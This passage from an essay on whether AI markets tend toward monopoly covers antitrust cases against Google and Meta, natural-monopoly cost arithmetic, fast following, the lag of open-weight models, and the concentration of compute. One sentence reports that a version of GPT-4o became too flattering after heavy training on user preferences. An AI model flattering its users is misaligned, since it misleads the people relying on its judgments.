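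A dominant firm can fall without the market becoming less concentrated. If another firm takes over its share, customers have no more choice than before. Facebook overtook MySpace and now has more than 3 billion monthly users, about 30 times MySpace's peak membership. BlackBerry's customers moved to phones running Apple's or Google's software.

In Lemley and Wansley's reading, Schumpeter thought a series of monopolies was the normal outcome, with firms competing to become the next one. On that view, the fall of AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry is evidence against a permanent AI monopoly, but not against a succession of temporary ones. Whether such a succession is acceptable depends on how long each monopoly lasts and what it charges.

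Customers can also face high prices in a market whose leaders change often. Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, were associated with a greater risk of displacement. This fits Schumpeter's idea that high profits attract challengers.

### The Microsoft, Google and Meta cases

Some defenders of antitrust argue that the US government's case against Microsoft gave Google room to grow. When Google was young, most people reached it through Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could have steered them toward its own search engine. The lawsuit and settlement made such tactics riskier. Mehta's findings lend some support to this argument. He concluded that default placement was the most efficient way to distribute a search engine and that Google had paid billions to secure it.

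Melugin gives the usual reply, that innovation would have overtaken Microsoft even without the antitrust case. Microsoft still makes Windows, a browser and a search engine, yet it has not taken the search market from Google. This is good evidence about today's Google but weaker evidence about the early 2000s, when Google had not yet built its lead and the case probably helped it.

Google then became the defendant. In 2024 Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through exclusive agreements that made it the default on phones and browsers. In his September 2025 remedies opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing treated it as a central issue.

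Mehta treated AI as a possible but unproven competitor to Google. He found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had declined for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI summaries had increased searches on Google by 1.5 to 2%, so AI may also have strengthened Google.

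The remedies reflect both possibilities. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for default placement. He had reasons unrelated to AI for both decisions, including the harm a payment ban would do to the companies Google pays. He did bar exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, and he extended the bar to its Gemini chatbot so that Google could not carry its dominance into AI. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors. The judgment lasts six years, and Cloudwards's *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Mehta as writing that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

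The FTC lost its monopolization case against Meta because of new competition. It had argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe in a market for keeping up with friends. Judge James Boasberg rejected this on November 18, 2025, and held that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). By then, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' posts, and most of the rest on videos from strangers, much as they would on TikTok.

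The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied heavily on experiments. In one, Meta's expert, the economist John List, paid people $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Much of the time they saved went to YouTube, TikTok and Meta's other app. India's 2020 ban on TikTok was a test in the other direction. Nine months later, Indians were spending 150% more time on Instagram, while a comparison group that List built from countries without a ban was spending about 25% more.

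Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market when TikTok and YouTube were included. Without YouTube, its share was 54%, down from 58% in 2022, and Boasberg thought even 54% was too little for a monopoly. He had not mentioned TikTok in his first two opinions in the case, in 2021 and 2022. The case is a strong example of the danger Thierer sees in judging a market from a static snapshot.

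TikTok has not displaced Meta the way Facebook displaced MySpace, however. Meta added a close copy of TikTok's short videos to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and its advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. Boasberg also ruled only that Meta had no current monopoly, because the law under which the FTC sued covers current or imminent violations. He acknowledged that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2012 and 2014, when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and even in 2020. If Meta had a monopoly in those years, it kept the profits and both apps. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

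## Whether network effects and compute make AI different

Even if leading technology firms still fall, the history of AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry may be a poor guide to AI. Developing a leading AI model costs far more than starting a social network did, but answering one more question with it costs little. Using a model may also produce data that improves it. A few companies own most of the world's *compute*, the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI models.

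### The critics' case

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application passes the request to one of OpenAI's models, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. New applications appear all the time, but Narechania and Sitaraman argue that an oligopoly controls the layers beneath them.

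Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning could be a natural monopoly. Training a model is a large fixed cost and running it is a small additional one, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company gains users. He also described a feedback loop in which the first product in a market collects data from its users before any competitor can, improves as a result, and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reject his conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), but treat his work with Sitaraman as representative of a wider literature, which includes *Concentrating Intelligence* by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra.

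Other critics focus more on who owns the infrastructure. The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win because AI developers need more and more of their cloud services, and because the three companies can sustain losses for longer than others. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, described data, compute and models as three chokepoints in a January 2026 speech that became Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). He argues that the large platforms grew up on an open internet, then closed it to newcomers, and are now doing the same in AI.

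Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that governments should set rules in advance, because waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. They think the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology is changing quickly. Thierer warns against relying on this kind of static snapshot, but his warning applies more strongly to models, which companies replace every few months, than to chips and data centres.

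### The natural-monopoly condition

If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, and two firms would supply Q1 and Q2, the condition for a natural monopoly is:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. One company with 20 million customers would spend $2 billion, half of it on training. Two companies that each trained a model and served 10 million customers would spend $1.5 billion each, or $3 billion in total. The condition therefore holds, because one company can serve the same customers for less than two can. At a price of $100 a year, the single company would break even, while the two competitors would each lose $500 million.

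The condition would still hold with 200 million customers, but it would matter much less. One company would spend $11 billion and two would together spend $12 billion, so the second training run would add 9% to the cost instead of 50%. A market can therefore meet the formal definition and still have room for several firms. It can also fail to meet the definition if serving extra customers becomes more expensive once a company runs short of capacity.

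*Fast following* means matching a leader's model some months later at much lower cost. Suppose that a follower trains an equally good model six months after the leader for a tenth of the money. These are the numbers of customers each company would need to recover its training cost within a year:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Customers needed at $100 a year | 20 million | 2 million |
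| Customers needed at $60 a year | 100 million | 10 million |

The leader could respond by cutting its price to just above $50. It has already paid for training, so it wouldn't lose money on each customer, while the follower would have little hope of recovering its $100 million. But the leader would also give up most of its own profit. Fast following therefore makes a monopoly harder to keep, but it also makes leading less profitable. If the leader expects prices to fall this far once a follower arrives, it has only six months to earn back its $1 billion. At $100 a year, it makes $25 per customer in that time, so it would need 40 million customers rather than 20 million.

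### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that training costs are small relative to the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that OpenAI spends around $5 billion running its models for users, while OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue is more than $13 billion. On these figures, if a second company trained its own model, the total cost of serving the same customers would rise by about 17%.

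That estimate probably understates the barrier, because it covers only a single training run. A company that wants to stay ahead has to keep paying for researchers, experiments and new models. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose a lot of money, and they attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a company must keep making that investment to stay competitive, it should be counted as a fixed cost.

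They give two reasons why followers can catch up cheaply. One is that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. They cite an estimate from researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, training an equal model would cost only about 40% less after six months, and it would take a little over two years for the cost to fall to one tenth.

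The other reason is that performance improves slowly as compute increases, following a power law. If a model's error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05 (a figure chosen for illustration), a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12% higher. Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. A follower can therefore get close to the leader for much less money, but some customers will pay a lot for a small difference.

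DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is Goldstein and Salib's main example. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Some analysts objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is a good answer for developers who come after DeepSeek, but someone had to pay for the research first. V3 also came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the comparison shows how cheap an old model becomes, not what it costs to match a new one within six months.

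Their reply on user data is stronger. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more text written by people. Much of the improvement now comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need a large supply of good problems and simulated environments for this, which they can build without many users. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one version of GPT-4o became too flattering.

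The results so far fit this account. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but OpenAI has not kept a clear lead in quality. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's best model close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record, reported in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If user data gave a decisive advantage, OpenAI should have a clear lead by now. User data could matter more again as developers train models for practical jobs. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, but they doubt that the number of users alone would decide who did this best.

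Chatbots also lack the kind of network effect social networks have, since a person's friends don't have to use the same chatbot. Goldstein and Salib point out that even that stronger effect did not prevent MySpace's decline. People can pay for two chatbots at once, perhaps because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

Wheeler instead sees the lock-in among developers whose applications depend on a company's model. He says hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how developers connected to GPT-3.5. Switching has become easier in at least one respect, because some competitors now accept requests in OpenAI's format. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried that Chinese model using a general command meant for any OpenAI-compatible service. A business would still have to check that its application worked as well with the new model, which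 could be most of the expense of switching for a complicated product.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize and argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements. About four leading companies, with followers a few months behind, might be close to that balance. Jamison's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (2026) likewise calls the fear that dominant AI firms will stifle innovation mostly wrong.

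Narechania and Sitaraman think the industry's present structure may hold back innovation by companies that build on the models. They disagree with Goldstein and Salib about policy less than it seems. Goldstein and Salib mainly oppose treating an AI company as a utility, with the government controlling its prices and quality, because nobody can predict which technical approach will succeed. They accept that measures meant to increase competition are consistent with their analysis, though they doubt government funding for new developers would achieve much.

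### How far behind the followers are

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models limit what the leaders can charge, because many companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking the score of each open-weight model and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. These are some of the gaps on the day the weights came out:

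| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the leader. The gap had grown by 29 days since its release only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag therefore depends on the date of measurement, but in each of these cases a follower reached the leader's earlier level within about six months.

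The gap is larger in some kinds of work. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A bank choosing a model to find weaknesses in its software would have had less choice than a general index suggests.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with a research advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, but the shorter catch-up times favour Goldstein and Salib.

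Models that catch up on tests have not always won customers. Wheeler cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper. Those shares imply that closed models earned about six times as much as open models for the same amount of use. DeepSeek-R1 scored well in early 2025, but according to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used it for economically valuable work.

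They think this changed in the summer of 2026, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. By August the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Market growth between March and August may explain part of that difference. In October, Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but companies with closed models were competing on price too. Willison noted that OpenAI already sold GPT-6.1 Sol for the same price as Kimi.

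Raschka's measure leaves out private models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If a lab holds a model for four months before releasing it, a follower that matches the model three months after its release is seven months behind the lab.

Holding models back could also slow followers down, because one way to catch up is *distillation*, training a new model on a better one's answers, and outsiders cannot collect answers from an unreleased model. The public lag is still the better measure for today's prices, because a company cannot charge for a model it doesn't sell.

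### Chips, cloud and the prospect of a bust

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They agree that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and that a company with power over them could capture much of the gain from AI. So even if their argument is right about models, customers might still end up paying a monopolist in chips or cloud computing.

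Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share rose while the amount of new capacity added each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year, even though newcomers usually find it easiest to gain ground in a market growing this fast. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these firms for compute. Partnerships with large firms make it easier for developers to enter the market, but they also leave some developers renting their most important input from a competitor.

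Still, the five owners compete with each other. According to Epoch AI, Google held the most compute at the end of 2025, largely because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Those chips also compete with Nvidia's. Goldstein and Salib describe Nvidia as a former near-monopoly that still earns high margins. Those margins suggest a good deal of pricing power, at least while demand for chips keeps rising. Schumpeter expected high profits to attract challengers, and Nvidia's have attracted AMD, Intel and Google. But these are large, established companies, and a startup like the young Facebook would find it much harder to enter the market.

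Moonshot's experience shows that a follower can build a strong model without much compute but may lack the capacity to serve everyone who wants to use it. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, yet the best open-weight model is Chinese. But Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights allowed other companies to run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. Those companies need chips too, so an open-weight release can end a developer's exclusive control of its model without weakening the owners of compute. This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's view that open-source AI is only an imperfect substitute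 for other competition.

The cost of this capacity could also change which firms survive. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in railroad history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. West (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. If demand fell short, firms with profitable businesses in advertising, shopping or software could wait for a recovery, while developers that depend on new investment might have to sell themselves.

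Wheeler's scenario is plausible, but it is a forecast. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the biggest technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash, which might leave them little for takeovers. US agencies can also challenge mergers under existing law, as the FTC did when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, but they might find it harder to object if the company for sale would otherwise close.

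Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also considers consolidation after a bust and suggests that open-weight models could be the useful assets left behind for later innovators. Anyone who had downloaded the models could keep using them whatever happened to the companies that made them, though many users would still have to rent chips to run them.
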